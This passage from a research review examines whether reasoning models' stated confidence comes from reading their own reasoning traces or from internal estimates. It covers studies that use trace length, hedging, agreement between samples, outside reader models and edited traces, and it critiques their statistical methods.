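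These estimates are crude because real confidence numbers are far from normally distributed and the AUROCs are averages over very different datasets. Still, they suggest a much weaker link than the near-perfect correlations that Hwang and colleagues reported, which probably came from averaging over levels of confidence.

Devic and colleagues also sorted OpenThinker2's answers by both stated confidence and trace length. Among answers with the same stated confidence, length still helped somewhat to predict which were right. Part of this may come from pooling all ten datasets. For example, among answers given with 85% confidence, the short traces could come mostly from trivia questions and the long ones mostly from graduate-level questions.

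The sum of the two signals usually does better than either signal alone. Pooling across datasets can't explain this, because Devic and colleagues scored the sum within each dataset. Their tables show it doing better in 109 of 120 cases, not the 110 they report. Eight of the 11 exceptions are on Folktexts and NonambigQA, where stated confidence alone did better.

Because the sum beats length, C is usually positive when length is the only cue. The sum's advantage over stated confidence may arise because the model doesn't use all the information in length, or because it uses that information but then loses some of it in rounding.

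Length seems to add more to stated confidence when the confidence scale is coarse. Adding it raised the average AUROC by about 6 points when the 32B reasoning models chose one of ten phrases, but by only about 2 points when they gave a number from 0 to 100. On the medical dataset MediQ, Skywork-OR1's phrases bunched closely around its overall accuracy and had an AUROC of 0.627, while its numbers had an AUROC of 0.709. When many answers have the same stated confidence, almost any other signal that breaks the ties will improve the ranking.

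### Confidence and agreement between samples

A reader of one trace may be unable to tell whether the model would give a different answer on the next attempt. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compared this uncertainty with stated confidence by running three open-weight reasoning models repeatedly on 17 tasks. Agreement is the share of samples that give the most common answer, and confidence is the average number stated in those samples. The combined score is the mean of the two. The results are average AUROCs.

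| Score | Maths | Other STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined, 8 samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining stated confidence with agreement between samples works better with two samples than either signal alone does with eight. If stated confidence were only an estimate of how often the model would repeat its answer, adding it to a good measure of agreement should help very little. But agreement over eight samples is a noisy measure, so some of the gain could come from averaging two imperfect measures of the same thing. Del and colleagues also found that the rank correlation between the two signals rose as they drew more samples, which would happen if more sampling revealed a shared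 source of uncertainty.

The extra information in stated confidence could come from the trace, since the agreement score uses only the final answers. It could also come from an internal estimate, and these results don't distinguish between the two.

Del and colleagues tried to extract confidence directly from hedging by having a judge read the finished trace in a separate pass and give a confidence score. In maths, the judge's AUROC was 0.676 when told to attend to hedging and expressions of certainty, compared with 0.738 when told to check whether the steps were valid. The hedging version also did worst of the six methods compared in the other two subject areas. The traces were the same each time, so the drop must come from the instructions. Hedging words seem to be a weaker guide to correctness than the reasoning around them.

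### Self-ratings with reasoning on and off

Some models can run with their reasoning mode on or off. If a model's confidence depends mainly on its long reasoning trace, switching the trace off should change how confidence relates to the model's knowledge.

In the preprint *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked models 200 factual questions and showed them a document with a wrong answer. Half of the questions were about famous subjects and half about obscure ones, judged by Wikipedia page views. The models had to reason step by step, rate their confidence from 1 to 5 and then answer. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran in both modes. The table shows how these two models' ratings correlated with whether they had known the fact beforehand and with whether they gave the document's answer.

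| Model | Reasoning mode | Confidence and prior knowledge | Confidence and following the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | On | 0.104 | −0.230 |
| Gemini | Off | 0.132 | −0.213 |
| Claude | On | 0.396 | 0.012 |
| Claude | Off | 0.387 | −0.022 |

Turning the reasoning mode on barely changed the correlations, so the additional trace doesn't seem to make the ratings more informative, at least on these questions. But the prompt made the models write out their reasoning in both modes, so the results don't compare confidence with and without a trace. A model that based its rating on that visible explanation could produce the same table. The correlations could also be similar even if the model rated individual questions differently in the two modes.

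The scale was a further problem. Gemini gave the top rating 91% of the time, which leaves little variation for anything to explain.

### The missing regression

None of these results gives Rₛ for a full set of surface cues. A limited search found no study that regresses stated confidence on several trace cues at once.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) has the closest design, relating trace features to correctness while controlling for trace length, model and question. On H-ARC, a set of reasoning problems, traces with right answers had 0.44 fewer hedges per 1,000 characters than traces with wrong answers (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.69). On Cortes, another set, the estimated difference was larger, at 0.82, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Traces with wrong answers were more repetitive on Cortes but not on H-ARC, and more varied vocabulary was associated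 with right answers on Cortes but wrong answers on H-ARC. The rate of self-correction showed no clear relationship with correctness on either set. If the relationship between cues and errors varies this much between tasks, a formula for stated confidence fitted to one benchmark may not work on another.

Each feature in that study has its own regression, so even with stated confidence in place of correctness the results wouldn't show what the cues explain together. Adding up separate shares would exaggerate it. For two cues, the joint share is

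R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with stated confidence and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Suppose length and a hedge count each correlate at −0.5 with confidence and at 0.8 with each other. Either one explains 25% of the variance alone, but together they explain only 28%. An overlap of this size is realistic. Althoubi found that a hedge count lost all of its value as a predictor of errors after a correction for length, and it may similarly add nothing to length as a predictor of confidence.

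A better study would collect many attempts at each question and fit something like

confidence = question + b₁·length + b₂·hedges + b₃·switches + … + error

where "question" is a separate baseline for every question. The coefficients would then depend only on differences between attempts at the same question, such as whether the model is less sure on the attempts where it hesitates more. Even this would not identify where the confidence comes from.

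### Why a high share could mislead

Without the separate baselines, cues can explain a lot of the variance in stated confidence even if the trace has no effect on it. Suppose that question difficulty has a correlation of 0.7 with trace length and −0.7 with stated confidence. If nothing else connects length and confidence, they will correlate at 0.7 × −0.7 = −0.49. Length will then appear to explain 24% of the variance in confidence, about as much as all the cues in the invented example.

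Jeripity Venkata's data contain a similar effect. Confidence had a rank correlation of 0.305 with the fame of the subject over all the questions, but −0.005 among the obscure subjects alone. The models tended to rate their confidence 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones, so any feature of the text that differed between the two groups would have correlated with confidence. Within the obscure group, the correlation between confidence and whether the model knew the fact was only 0.134, which is about 2% of the variance.

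Comparing attempts at the same question removes this effect, but it can't rule out a common cause. The model may be less certain on some attempts than on others, and this could affect both the cues and its stated confidence. The cues would then explain much of the variation in confidence between attempts, even though deleting every "wait" would leave confidence unchanged. Cheng and colleagues found some support for a shared internal state. They used stated confidence alone to identify a direction in the models' internal activations, and this direction was also related to how firmly the models committed to an answer in the trace.

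### Why a low share could mislead

Coarse confidence ratings reduce the share of variance that a regression can attribute to the cues. Skywork-OR1 could give any whole number from 0 to 100, but the histogram in Devic and colleagues' paper shows only multiples of 5, with peaks at 85 and 95. Gemini's ratings are a more extreme case. Suppose a model's underlying confidence is exactly equal to one normally distributed cue, and the model gives a rating of 5 when the cue is in the top 91% of its distribution and 4 otherwise. The cue determines every rating, but its correlation with the ratings is only 0.57, so a linear regression would attribute only 32% of the variance to it.

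Random variation in the reports sets another limit. People with identical cues in front of them often don't make identical judgments, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, and a model that samples its words may say 85% on one occasion and 90% on another after exactly the same trace. Write the stated confidence as

Y = T + e

where T is the average number the model would state after that trace, over many repetitions, and e is the random deviation on one occasion. The reliability of the reports is the share of their variance that comes from T:

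reliability = Var(T) / Var(Y)

The reliability of stated confidence is the correlation between two separate reports on the same traces. Nothing in the text can predict the random error e, so no set of cues can explain a larger share of the variance in stated confidence than the reliability, and Rₛ can't exceed the square root of the reliability.

If the reliability in the invented example were 0.60, the cues' 25% would be 42% of the variance that anything in the text could explain. Unreliability also limits how well a reader model can predict the stated confidence. Even an exact copy of the model, reading the same traces and stating its confidence once for each, would correlate with the original at only 0.60. An outside reader with a correlation of 0.55 would therefore do almost as well as the copy. With perfectly reliable reports, the copy's correlation would be 1, and the outside reader's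 0.55 would be far below it.

To measure reliability, a researcher would keep each trace fixed and sample only the confidence number several times. The limited search found no study that reports this. The closest data are Del and colleagues' repeated samples, but each sample has a new trace, so differences in confidence could come from the reasoning or from chance in the final number. Averaging eight samples instead of using one raised the AUROC of stated confidence by 10 points in maths, which suggests that single reports vary a good deal from run to run. In law it rose by only 2 points, from 0.574 to 0.594, so variation between runs can't be the main reason stated confidence is such a poor guide there.

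Devic and colleagues avoided sampling randomness by running their 32B models at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next word, so the same trace should lead to the same stated confidence every time. Jeripity Venkata tested GPT-4o on obscure facts at temperatures 0 and 1. The correlation between its confidence and following the document was −0.726 at temperature 0 and −0.735 at temperature 1, so sampling noise did little to weaken that relationship.

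Opposite relationships can also cancel out when researchers pool their data. In the same study, Claude's confidence had almost no correlation with following the document across all questions and instructions. But the correlation was −0.587 for obscure facts, excluding the condition that told the model to rely only on the document. A count that combines repeated checks with changes of answer could hide opposite effects on confidence in the same way.

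The last difficulty is that countable cues leave out most of what a trace contains. The earlier trace about numbers divisible by 6 or 8 ended with 85% confidence. Suppose that in a second trace with the same length, hesitation markers and switch from one answer to another, the model also writes out every number on both lists and states 95% confidence. A regression on the cues would leave the ten-point difference unexplained. If writing out the lists also makes the answer more likely to be right, C goes up too. Yet the model could have based its confidence entirely on the text, and a person who read both traces would see why the second deserved more confidence.

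## Experiments with outside readers of the trace

A reader model can use anything in the trace, including the quality of the arguments, while a regression can use only the cues that somebody thought to count. If a reader that sees only the trace can reproduce the model's stated confidence, the text is enough to explain that confidence, although the model may still have used an internal estimate that agrees with the text. If the model's confidence predicts its errors better than any reader's judgment does, either the model is using something the readers lack or the readers were too weak to make full use of the text.

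Studies also differ in what the reader predicts, which may be the model's confidence, its answer, or whether the answer is right. Only predicting confidence directly tests where stated confidence comes from. A reader who knows the subject can spot a wrong answer without knowing how confident the model was.

### Podolak and Verma's reader

Podolak and Verma start from two hypotheses. The "intrinsic latent variable" hypothesis is that the model has a hidden belief state and can express it as a percentage. The "self-sampling" hypothesis is that the model has no reliable hidden estimate and must write out alternatives before it can judge how uncertain it is. If the second hypothesis is right, the percentage summarizes the alternatives in the trace, so an outside reader should be able to recover it from the trace. This second hypothesis is close to the broad form of the self-observation account.

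They tested R1-32B on 270 open-ended questions. Of these, 125 came from two maths datasets, one of grade-school problems and one of competition problems, and the other 145 were mostly questions of fact. The reader was GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI. It worked in four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini reads the whole trace and lists the candidate answers in it.
2. The researchers give each candidate a letter and add an option for "none" or "unknown".
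3. GPT-4o-mini picks the letter of the answer it expects R1-32B to give, and the researchers record the probability it assigns to each letter.
4. They calculate the entropy of those probabilities, which is the reader's uncertainty score.

In the counting example from the beginning, a reader that gave 23 a probability of 95% and 26 the other 5% would have an entropy of 0.20, compared with 0.67 for a 60/40 split.

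When the researchers forced R1-32B's traces to about 3,400 tokens, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.851 and the reader's entropy had one of 0.841. The absolute rank correlation between confidence and entropy was 0.57 (high entropy goes with low confidence). Podolak and Verma conclude that almost the entire confidence signal is accessible in the trace, and that the model has no directly accessible notion of uncertainty.

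The near-tie in AUROC doesn't support this, because two scores can be equally good at finding errors and still rank individual answers differently. Suppose answers A and B are right and C and D are wrong. From most to least confident, the model ranks them A, C, B, D and the reader ranks them B, D, A, C. Each ranks the right answer higher in three of the four pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so both have an AUROC of 0.75, but the rank correlation between their rankings is −0.6.

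A rank correlation of 0.57 means that the two scores share about a third of their variance in ranks (0.57² = 0.32). Even that overstates the agreement. Any two scores that both track correctness will correlate, whether or not they have anything else in common. If both are normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers, their overall correlation is

r = (ρ + k) / (1 + k), where k = p(1 − p)d²

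Here p is the share of right answers, d is the gap between the average scores for right and wrong answers in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between the two scores within each of those groups. An AUROC of 0.85 corresponds to a d of about 1.47. If 63% of the answers were right, as they were for R1-32B with up to 500 reasoning tokens, k is about 0.5. Two scores related only through correctness (ρ = 0) would then still correlate at 0.33. The observed 0.57 implies a ρ of only about 0.35.

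This estimate is rough because stated confidence is far from normally distributed. If it is about right, the formula used earlier for adding length to confidence predicts an AUROC of about 0.89 for the model's and the reader's scores combined, which would mean that each score contains information about errors that the other lacks. The study is also small, with around 100 wrong answers, so the margin of error on the one-point difference in AUROC is roughly five points either way.

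The modest correlation doesn't show that R1-32B has direct access either, because the reader was predicting the model's answer, not its stated confidence. If a trace contains only one candidate answer and expressions of doubt about it throughout, the reader can be sure which answer is coming even though the model states 60% confidence. A reader asked to estimate the stated confidence might have agreed with the model more closely.

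The reader's success is harder to interpret because GPT-4o-mini had to add "the correct answer" to its list in the first step, even if the trace never mentioned it. This adds nothing when R1-32B's answer is right, but if R1-32B never considered the right answer, the list gets an extra option, which can raise the entropy no matter how settled the trace is. GPT-4o-mini may also know the correct answer and give it some probability, even though it was told to predict R1-32B's answer and not to offer its own.

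The other instruction told R1-32B to keep reassessing its confidence while it reasoned. In the paper's example, which asks where the Fitzwilliam Museum is, the trace contains "I'm pretty confident about that" before the model states 95%. A reader can notice remarks like this, but they don't show how the model arrived at them. They may be early reports of the internal estimate behind the final figure.

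The experiment establishes that a small outside model with the trace can flag R1-32B's errors about as well as R1-32B's own confidence does. That is compatible with self-observation, but showing that the trace holds nearly the whole signal would require much closer agreement than 0.57.

### Judging one's own temperature

A better design gives every reader the same text and task, and changes only the judging model. Song and colleagues did this in their study of sampling temperature, using GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini Flash models.

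| Condition | Who judges the temperature | What the judge works from |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | The model that wrote the sentence, in the same response | Its own prompt and sentence |
| Within-model | The same model in a new session | The sentence and a description of the prompt |
| Across-model | A different model | The sentence and a description of the prompt |

The sentences came from temperature settings of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above, on a scale from 0 to 2. The last two conditions give the cleanest comparison because the wording is identical and every judge runs at temperature 0. In self-reflection, the model writes its verdict at the temperature under test, so a high setting might garble both the sentence and the verdict.

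A model could in principle have an advantage here. Temperature takes effect when the software picks a token, after the model has calculated the probabilities. At a high temperature, the software picks more tokens that the model gave a low probability. Running the same model over the sentence again would reveal which tokens those were, while a different model could only estimate them. Readers can't see these probabilities in the text, just as they couldn't see the comma's 40% probability in the counting example.

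The models made no use of it, and did no better than chance, both when judging themselves and when judging another model. Since none of them could do the task, the tie is weak evidence about whether a model has an advantage in judging itself on tasks it can do. Models' confidence usually predicts whether their answers are correct at well above chance, and a single short sentence gives a judge much less information than a reasoning trace.

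### Giving a model its own trace

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the within-model condition for confidence. Three reasoning models from early 2025 answered questions and stated their confidence. In a new session, each model then received the question and its own trace, which the prompt attributed to "a model", and again stated its confidence in the answer. The prompt had three versions.

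| Version | Instruction | Does the prompt include the first confidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Think about the trace | Yes |
| Medium | Identify its flaws | Yes |
| High | Identify its flaws | No |

The questions came from GPQA, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several implicit steps) and SimpleQA (obscure facts). The results depended on the model:

- **o3-mini** became less overconfident and better calibrated, especially on SimpleQA with the two prompts that asked for flaws.
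- **DeepSeek R1** changed in the same direction.
- **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** became more overconfident. The share of its ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled, and its calibration got worse, particularly on StrategyQA and SimpleQA. It had been the best calibrated of the three.

For example, on one chemistry question that all three models got wrong, o3-mini first stated 95% confidence. After rereading its reasoning, it stated 95%, 75% and 80% with the Low, Medium and High prompts. Claude went from 90% to 95% with all three prompts and found no significant flaws in its reasoning.

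Mei and colleagues attribute the improvement in o3-mini and R1 to the models finding flaws and hallucinations in their traces. However, calibration error can fall without a model finding any particular error. All the models got less than 40% of SimpleQA right. A model that is right 40% of the time and always states 90% confidence has a calibration error of 0.50, which falls to 0.30 if it always states 70%. On StrategyQA, where the models were far more accurate, the High prompt slightly increased the average error, as it would if it made the models less confident in every answer. An AUROC for each session would show whether rereading helped the models tell right answers from wrong ones, but the study measures only calibration.

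If a model's confidence depended only on its trace, it should state about the same confidence when it reads that trace again. None of the three prompts tests this properly. The Low prompt is neutral but includes the first confidence, so o3-mini may have copied its earlier 95%. The High prompt leaves out the number but asks the model to look for flaws. The trace can also still reveal the first confidence, as when o3-mini's trace on the chemistry question ends by choosing an option "with high confidence".

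A model rereading its answer can also see less text than it originally generated. For models that don't reveal their full reasoning, such as o3-mini, Mei and colleagues asked for a reasoning trace as part of the response. When o3-mini reread its chemistry answer with the Medium prompt, it wrote that the explanation skipped mechanistic steps. It may have worked through those steps in the hidden trace.

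### One model's confidence in another's answers

Mei and colleagues didn't have the models read one another's traces, but Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) did something similar with ordinary models in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether either model's responses to MMLU questions were correct. The responses averaged 198 tokens, though some included more than 1,000 tokens of working on maths questions. The confidence score was the probability of the word "yes", not a stated percentage.

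When shown the response, Qwen was better than Llama at predicting both models' mistakes. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the answers (83.5% of MMLU, compared with 78.3% for Llama). A reader's greater knowledge can hide any advantage a weaker model has in judging itself, so they had each model predict from the question alone. The two then did about equally well on either model's answers.

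An appendix repeats the comparison with smaller models. The fairest summary takes one average over the two cases where a model predicts its own correctness and another over the two where it predicts the other model's. Each model counts once as predictor and once as target in each average, so a generally stronger predictor can't bias the comparison. These averages are calculated from the published AUROCs.

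| Pair of models | Training to predict correctness | Predicting itself | Predicting the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | None | 0.617 | 0.588 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | On questions without responses | 0.729 | 0.720 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | On questions without responses | 0.738 | 0.733 |

Self-prediction is ahead every time, but only by 0.5 to 3 points, which could easily be noise with two models in each comparison. Xiao and colleagues found no consistent advantage in their tests. They also found that the wording of a response helps predict whether it is right, even when the predictor already has the question and the chosen option, so outside readers may be relying partly on style.

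Training changes what a model's confidence reflects, which complicates comparisons like these. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The trained confidence followed accuracy on questions close to the training data. On more distant topics, it mostly followed how concentrated the model's probabilities were on one option, and was far too high when the model consistently chose the same wrong answer. An outsider could learn the first pattern from enough graded answers. The second depends on the model's own probabilities, but an outsider could estimate those by sampling many answers.

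Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, compared 20 models without training them. On six benchmarks, they asked each model whether it could answer a question, yes or no. For each pair of models, they then looked at the questions where one said yes and the other no. If models know their own abilities, the one that said yes should do better on these questions. It did only slightly better, and the difference disappeared after they corrected for some models being more accurate overall. A model's confidence was about as good at predicting another model's performance as at predicting its own.

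On factual benchmarks, the models mostly agreed about which questions were hard but differed in how readily they said they could answer them. This fits the question-type account, but in the main version of the test the models gave their confidence before attempting the question, so there was no trace of an attempt for them to observe. Reasoning models sometimes attempted the question anyway. The result initially looked different on a maths benchmark, but Moran and Whiting found that reasoning models were trying to solve the problems when asked whether they could, which gave them an advantage over models that answered straight away.

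They also trained a simple classifier on surface features of the text that models wrote while judging their confidence. It matched or beat the models' own yes-or-no judgments on three of the six benchmarks. This suggests that the text contains information the models fail to use, which is hard to reconcile with a strict form of self-observation. But the comparison favours the classifier, which learned from graded examples and could correct for a model that says yes too often.

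If models find the same questions hard, that might also hide a real advantage in using a model's own hidden states to predict whether it will be right. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict one model's correctness from hidden states recorded as either that model or another read the question. Over all questions, the model's own states gave little or no advantage. But the three models they tested were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so signs that one model would succeed were usually signs that the others would too.

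Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, the model's own states now predicted its correctness better than the outside model's states in all nine comparisons, by about 5%. On maths, they still gave no advantage. The 5% probably exaggerates the advantage on ordinary questions, because when exactly one model is right, any sign that the outside model will succeed is misleading about the other. Still, if the hidden states held only information about the question, the model's own states should not have been better predictors so consistently.

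These classifiers measure what is in a model's hidden states, which might include private information about whether it remembers a fact without that information affecting its stated confidence. The contrast between facts and maths still matters for reasoning traces, because it is hard to infer from a question whether a particular model remembers a date, while the difficulty of a calculation is largely visible to anyone who can do it. Outside readers may therefore come closer to matching a model on maths than on trivia. The headline figures from Podolak and Verma pool the two, which could hide this difference.

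### A comparison that would separate the accounts

A decisive experiment would have the model that wrote the traces, a similar model and a different one all read them. For R1-32B, the similar model could be QwQ-32B, which has the same base model but different training, and the different one could be Gemma-3-27B. Each would read the trace with the question, the trace without it, and the question alone. Traces often restate the question, so those restatements would have to be edited out of the trace-only version.

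R1-32B should write its traces without instructions to discuss its confidence, and the researchers should cut the traces off before any confidence number appears. The readers would then separately estimate R1-32B's stated confidence and the chance that its answer is right. If showing readers the question along with the trace improves only the second estimate, they are probably solving the problem themselves.

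The same-model reader needs two versions. In the first, R1-32B continues from the exact original text and states its confidence again. This measures the reliability of the stated confidence, which sets a ceiling for the other readers. In the second, R1-32B reads the trace in a new session as someone else's work.

| Result | Account it favours |
|---|---|
| All three readers come close to the ceiling with the trace alone | Self-observation or a common cause |
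| Readers do as well with only the question | Question type |
| R1-32B stays ahead of both other readers, even when they have the question and trace | Direct access |
| Other readers find more errors but don't reproduce R1-32B's confidence | None, since they may just know more |

Having R1-32B attempt each question several times would show whether a reader can tell its more confident attempts from its less confident ones, which a reader who sees only the question can't do. The researchers should also report the questions where R1-32B and the reader disagree about the answer, since agreement elsewhere could arise because both find the same questions hard.

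Even a perfect match between the readers and R1-32B would support self-observation and a common cause equally. To distinguish the two, researchers have to change the trace and see whether the model's confidence changes too.

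## Experiments that alter the trace and ask for confidence again

If researchers edit a trace and ask the same model the same question again, a consistent change in its stated confidence must come from the edit, not from the difficulty of the question.

However, an edit rarely changes only the cue. In the counting example from the beginning, deleting "Wait, 24 is on both lists" removes a hesitation marker, but it also removes the reason for subtracting 3. Deleting only "Wait" keeps the argument but still shortens the trace. If another model rewrites the trace, the style may also change.

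If the model continues writing after an edit, it may add or drop hesitations of its own, so the experiment can change the amount of hesitation along with whatever the researchers meant to change. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), reasoning models often expressed doubt right after an edit and took about five sentences to return to their usual rate. Paraphrasing instead reduced the doubt they expressed for the rest of the trace, because they continued in the style of the paraphrase.

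### Forcing the model to reason for longer

Podolak and Verma controlled the length of R1-32B's traces. Whenever the model stopped early, the software appended "Wait," to make it continue. When the token budget ran out, the software ended the trace and the model gave its answer and its confidence as a percentage. With no reasoning, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 and accuracy was 41%. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy to 63%. Average confidence stayed near 95% for right answers but fell to about 80% for wrong ones.

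Length alone can't explain this. All the traces at a given budget were about equally long, so the model couldn't have used length to tell which of its answers were wrong. The number of times "wait" appeared is also an unlikely explanation. The software inserted the word most often in traces the model tried to end early, and the studies of trace length suggest that such traces more often lead to right answers. If every "wait" lowered the model's confidence, its confidence in right answers should have fallen considerably, but on average it hardly changed.

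The rise in accuracy makes the fall in confidence harder to interpret. On 270 questions, going from 41% to 63% right cuts wrong answers from about 159 to 100. If the model mostly corrected errors it had been sure of, average confidence in the remaining errors would fall even if the model became no less sure of any of them. The results for factual questions suggest this isn't the whole explanation, since accuracy barely changed there but AUROC still rose a lot.

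| Questions | Reasoning | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | None | 51% | 0.66 |
| Facts | About 220 tokens | 53% | 0.84 |
| Maths | None | 27% | 0.59 |
| Maths | About 220 tokens | 56% | 0.73 |

Podolak and Verma argue that the model has no latent estimate of uncertainty to report, because its confidence is barely better than chance before it reasons. But the overall score of 0.56 is lower than the score for either kind of question. This would happen if the model was more confident about maths than about facts when it couldn't reason first. The score for facts alone is 0.66, which is clearly better than chance. A longer trace also gives the model more computation, not just more text, so an internal estimate could improve with length. Comparing real traces with irrelevant text of the same length would help separate the effects of computation and text.

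R1-32B was also following the instruction to keep reassessing its confidence, so a longer trace contained more explicit self-assessments. The final percentage may partly repeat the last one.

### Deleting alternatives and backtracking

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured stated confidence at 11 points in each trace, from 0% to 100% of its length. They cut the trace off at each point and made the model answer and choose one of ten confidence levels. The factual questions came from TriviaQA and NonambigQA, where reasoning improves accuracy only a little.

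Reasoning models' confidence became a better indicator of errors as the trace went on. For GLM-Z1 on TriviaQA, AUROC rose by about 0.026 with each tenth of the trace, while accuracy rose by only 0.009. For R1-32B the figures were 0.008 and 0.003. Non-reasoning models showed no such trend in AUROC.

In one example, researchers asked R1-32B who set up the Athenian council of 500. It answered Cleisthenes wherever they cut the trace, but its confidence dropped when it brought up Pericles and recovered when it rejected him. The broad form of self-observation predicts this pattern, though an internal estimate could also fall and rise at the same points.

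To find out which parts of the trace matter, Yoon and colleagues edited R1-32B's traces and gave them back to the model. They first removed a closing passage in which the model, as prompted, assessed its own confidence. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to make two further edits. One removed hedges such as "I think" and "maybe", and the other removed everything that didn't directly support the final answer, including alternatives and backtracking.

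| Trace given to R1-32B | TriviaQA calibration error | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA calibration error | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No closing self-assessment | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

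Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original in every condition except the last, where it was about three points lower. Removing the self-assessment lowered AUROC by only two or three points. This suggests that the instruction to reason about confidence accounts for only a small part of what Podolak and Verma found, at least on factual questions.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that alternatives and backtracking matter most, because removing them made every measure worse than it was with the complete trace. But GPT-4.1 worked only on the part of the trace before the self-assessment, so the second row of the table is probably the fairer comparison. Compared with that row, removing alternatives and backtracking lowered AUROC by three points on TriviaQA and raised it by one point on NonambigQA.

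The edits had a larger effect on the model's overall confidence. If nearly all of the calibration error is overconfidence, which is likely on NonambigQA, average stated confidence is roughly accuracy plus calibration error. By that estimate, it is about 68% without the self-assessment, 76% without hedges, 84% without alternatives or backtracking, and 82% with no trace at all.

Removing the alternatives from R1-32B's trace raises its stated confidence by about 16 points, though its answers stay nearly the same. The text of the trace therefore affects stated confidence, which rules out a strict account in which confidence depends only on question type. The model could still have direct access to its internal estimate, since the edit may have changed that estimate too.

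After the visible doubts were removed, the model could still tell its right answers from its wrong ones nearly as well. The direct-access account predicts this, but the remaining text may also have contained clues to whether an answer was right. A trace that supports its answer with specific facts probably deserves more confidence than one that relies on a vague association, and an outside reader could notice the difference. Showing the shortened traces to a reader model would help test whether they contain such clues.

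Deleting alternatives also makes the trace much shorter (from about 250 words to about 60 in the published example) and removes most of its hedges. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of alternatives from the effects of length and hedging.

Yoon and colleagues also extended traces beyond their natural length by appending "Wait," at the end. On NonambigQA, this didn't reliably improve calibration further. They suggest that the quality of the reasoning matters more than its quantity. This is compatible with Podolak and Verma's results on factual questions, where much of the gain came within the first 220 tokens. R1-32B often produces about that many tokens on such questions anyway.

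### Editing only the hedges

The edit that removed hedges is the most relevant to the narrow form of self-observation. It seems to have raised average confidence by about 8 points on NonambigQA, as that account predicts. But it also raised AUROC on both datasets. If R1-32B had been relying on its hedges to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, removing them should have lowered AUROC.

Yoon and colleagues say AUROC was higher without the hedges because the model then used only two confidence levels. It stated 95% or 65% for almost every TriviaQA answer, and its answers were mostly right at 95% and mostly wrong at 65%. However, merging levels of an informative score normally lowers AUROC because it creates more ties, so the edit must also have changed which answers got the higher confidence.

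This may be because GPT-4.1 could answer many of the questions correctly. It was supposed to keep the content the same, but it might have rewritten true claims a little more firmly than false ones. R1-32B's confidence would then partly reflect GPT-4.1's ability to recognize true claims.

The edit also changed some of the argument. In the published example, the model is trying to recall which country awards the Order of the Elephant. The edit changes "might be one of" Denmark's orders to "is one of them", and turns the model's remark that it doesn't recall any such order in Sweden or Norway into a statement that there are none. On a factual question, how clearly the model recalls something is part of the evidence, so removing the hedge makes the evidence look stronger.

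The edited example also still contains "Wait, maybe it's from another country." Yoon and colleagues checked 100 edited traces and accepted 91, but if those included passages like this one, the experiment hardly tests the effect of "wait". The instructions to GPT-4.1 also covered expressions of confidence, such as "I'm pretty confident", so the edit removed signs of certainty as well as signs of doubt.

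Other studies have isolated the wording better but didn't measure the model's own confidence. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) studied how tone affects readers' trust. It compared hedged, neutral and confident versions of the same explanations, made by swapping words such as "perhaps" and "definitely", and checked that the versions didn't differ in other ways such as length.

*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) reports that adding words such as "possibly" and "certainly" to plain factual statements had inconsistent effects on calibration. For two instruction-tuned Gemma models, adding "certainly" reduced overconfidence. These statements weren't reasoning traces, and the study measured confidence from the models' probabilities, not from a stated number.

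*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) added doubt in the form of numbers. Four ordinary models of 7 to 15 billion parameters solved maths problems and stated their confidence after every step. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first error in each failed solution. The models' average confidence at that step was still between 95% and 99.9%.

Theron compared these errors with correct steps at the same point in other attempts at the same problem. Confidence that the solution was on track fell at most 1.2 points more at the errors than at the correct steps. Because the comparison holds the problem fixed, it shows that these models' confidence contained almost no information about whether a particular attempt had gone wrong.

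Theron then replaced the confidence figures at the error with 10% or 95% and let the model continue. The models recovered from the error 4 to 23 percentage points more often with the 10% figure. But inserting low confidence after a correct step made them abandon good reasoning and lowered the share of problems they solved by up to 23 points. The models used written doubt when it was there, even though they almost never produced it at the right moment. The experiment measured whether they solved the problem, so it doesn't show how the inserted doubt would have affected a final confidence rating.

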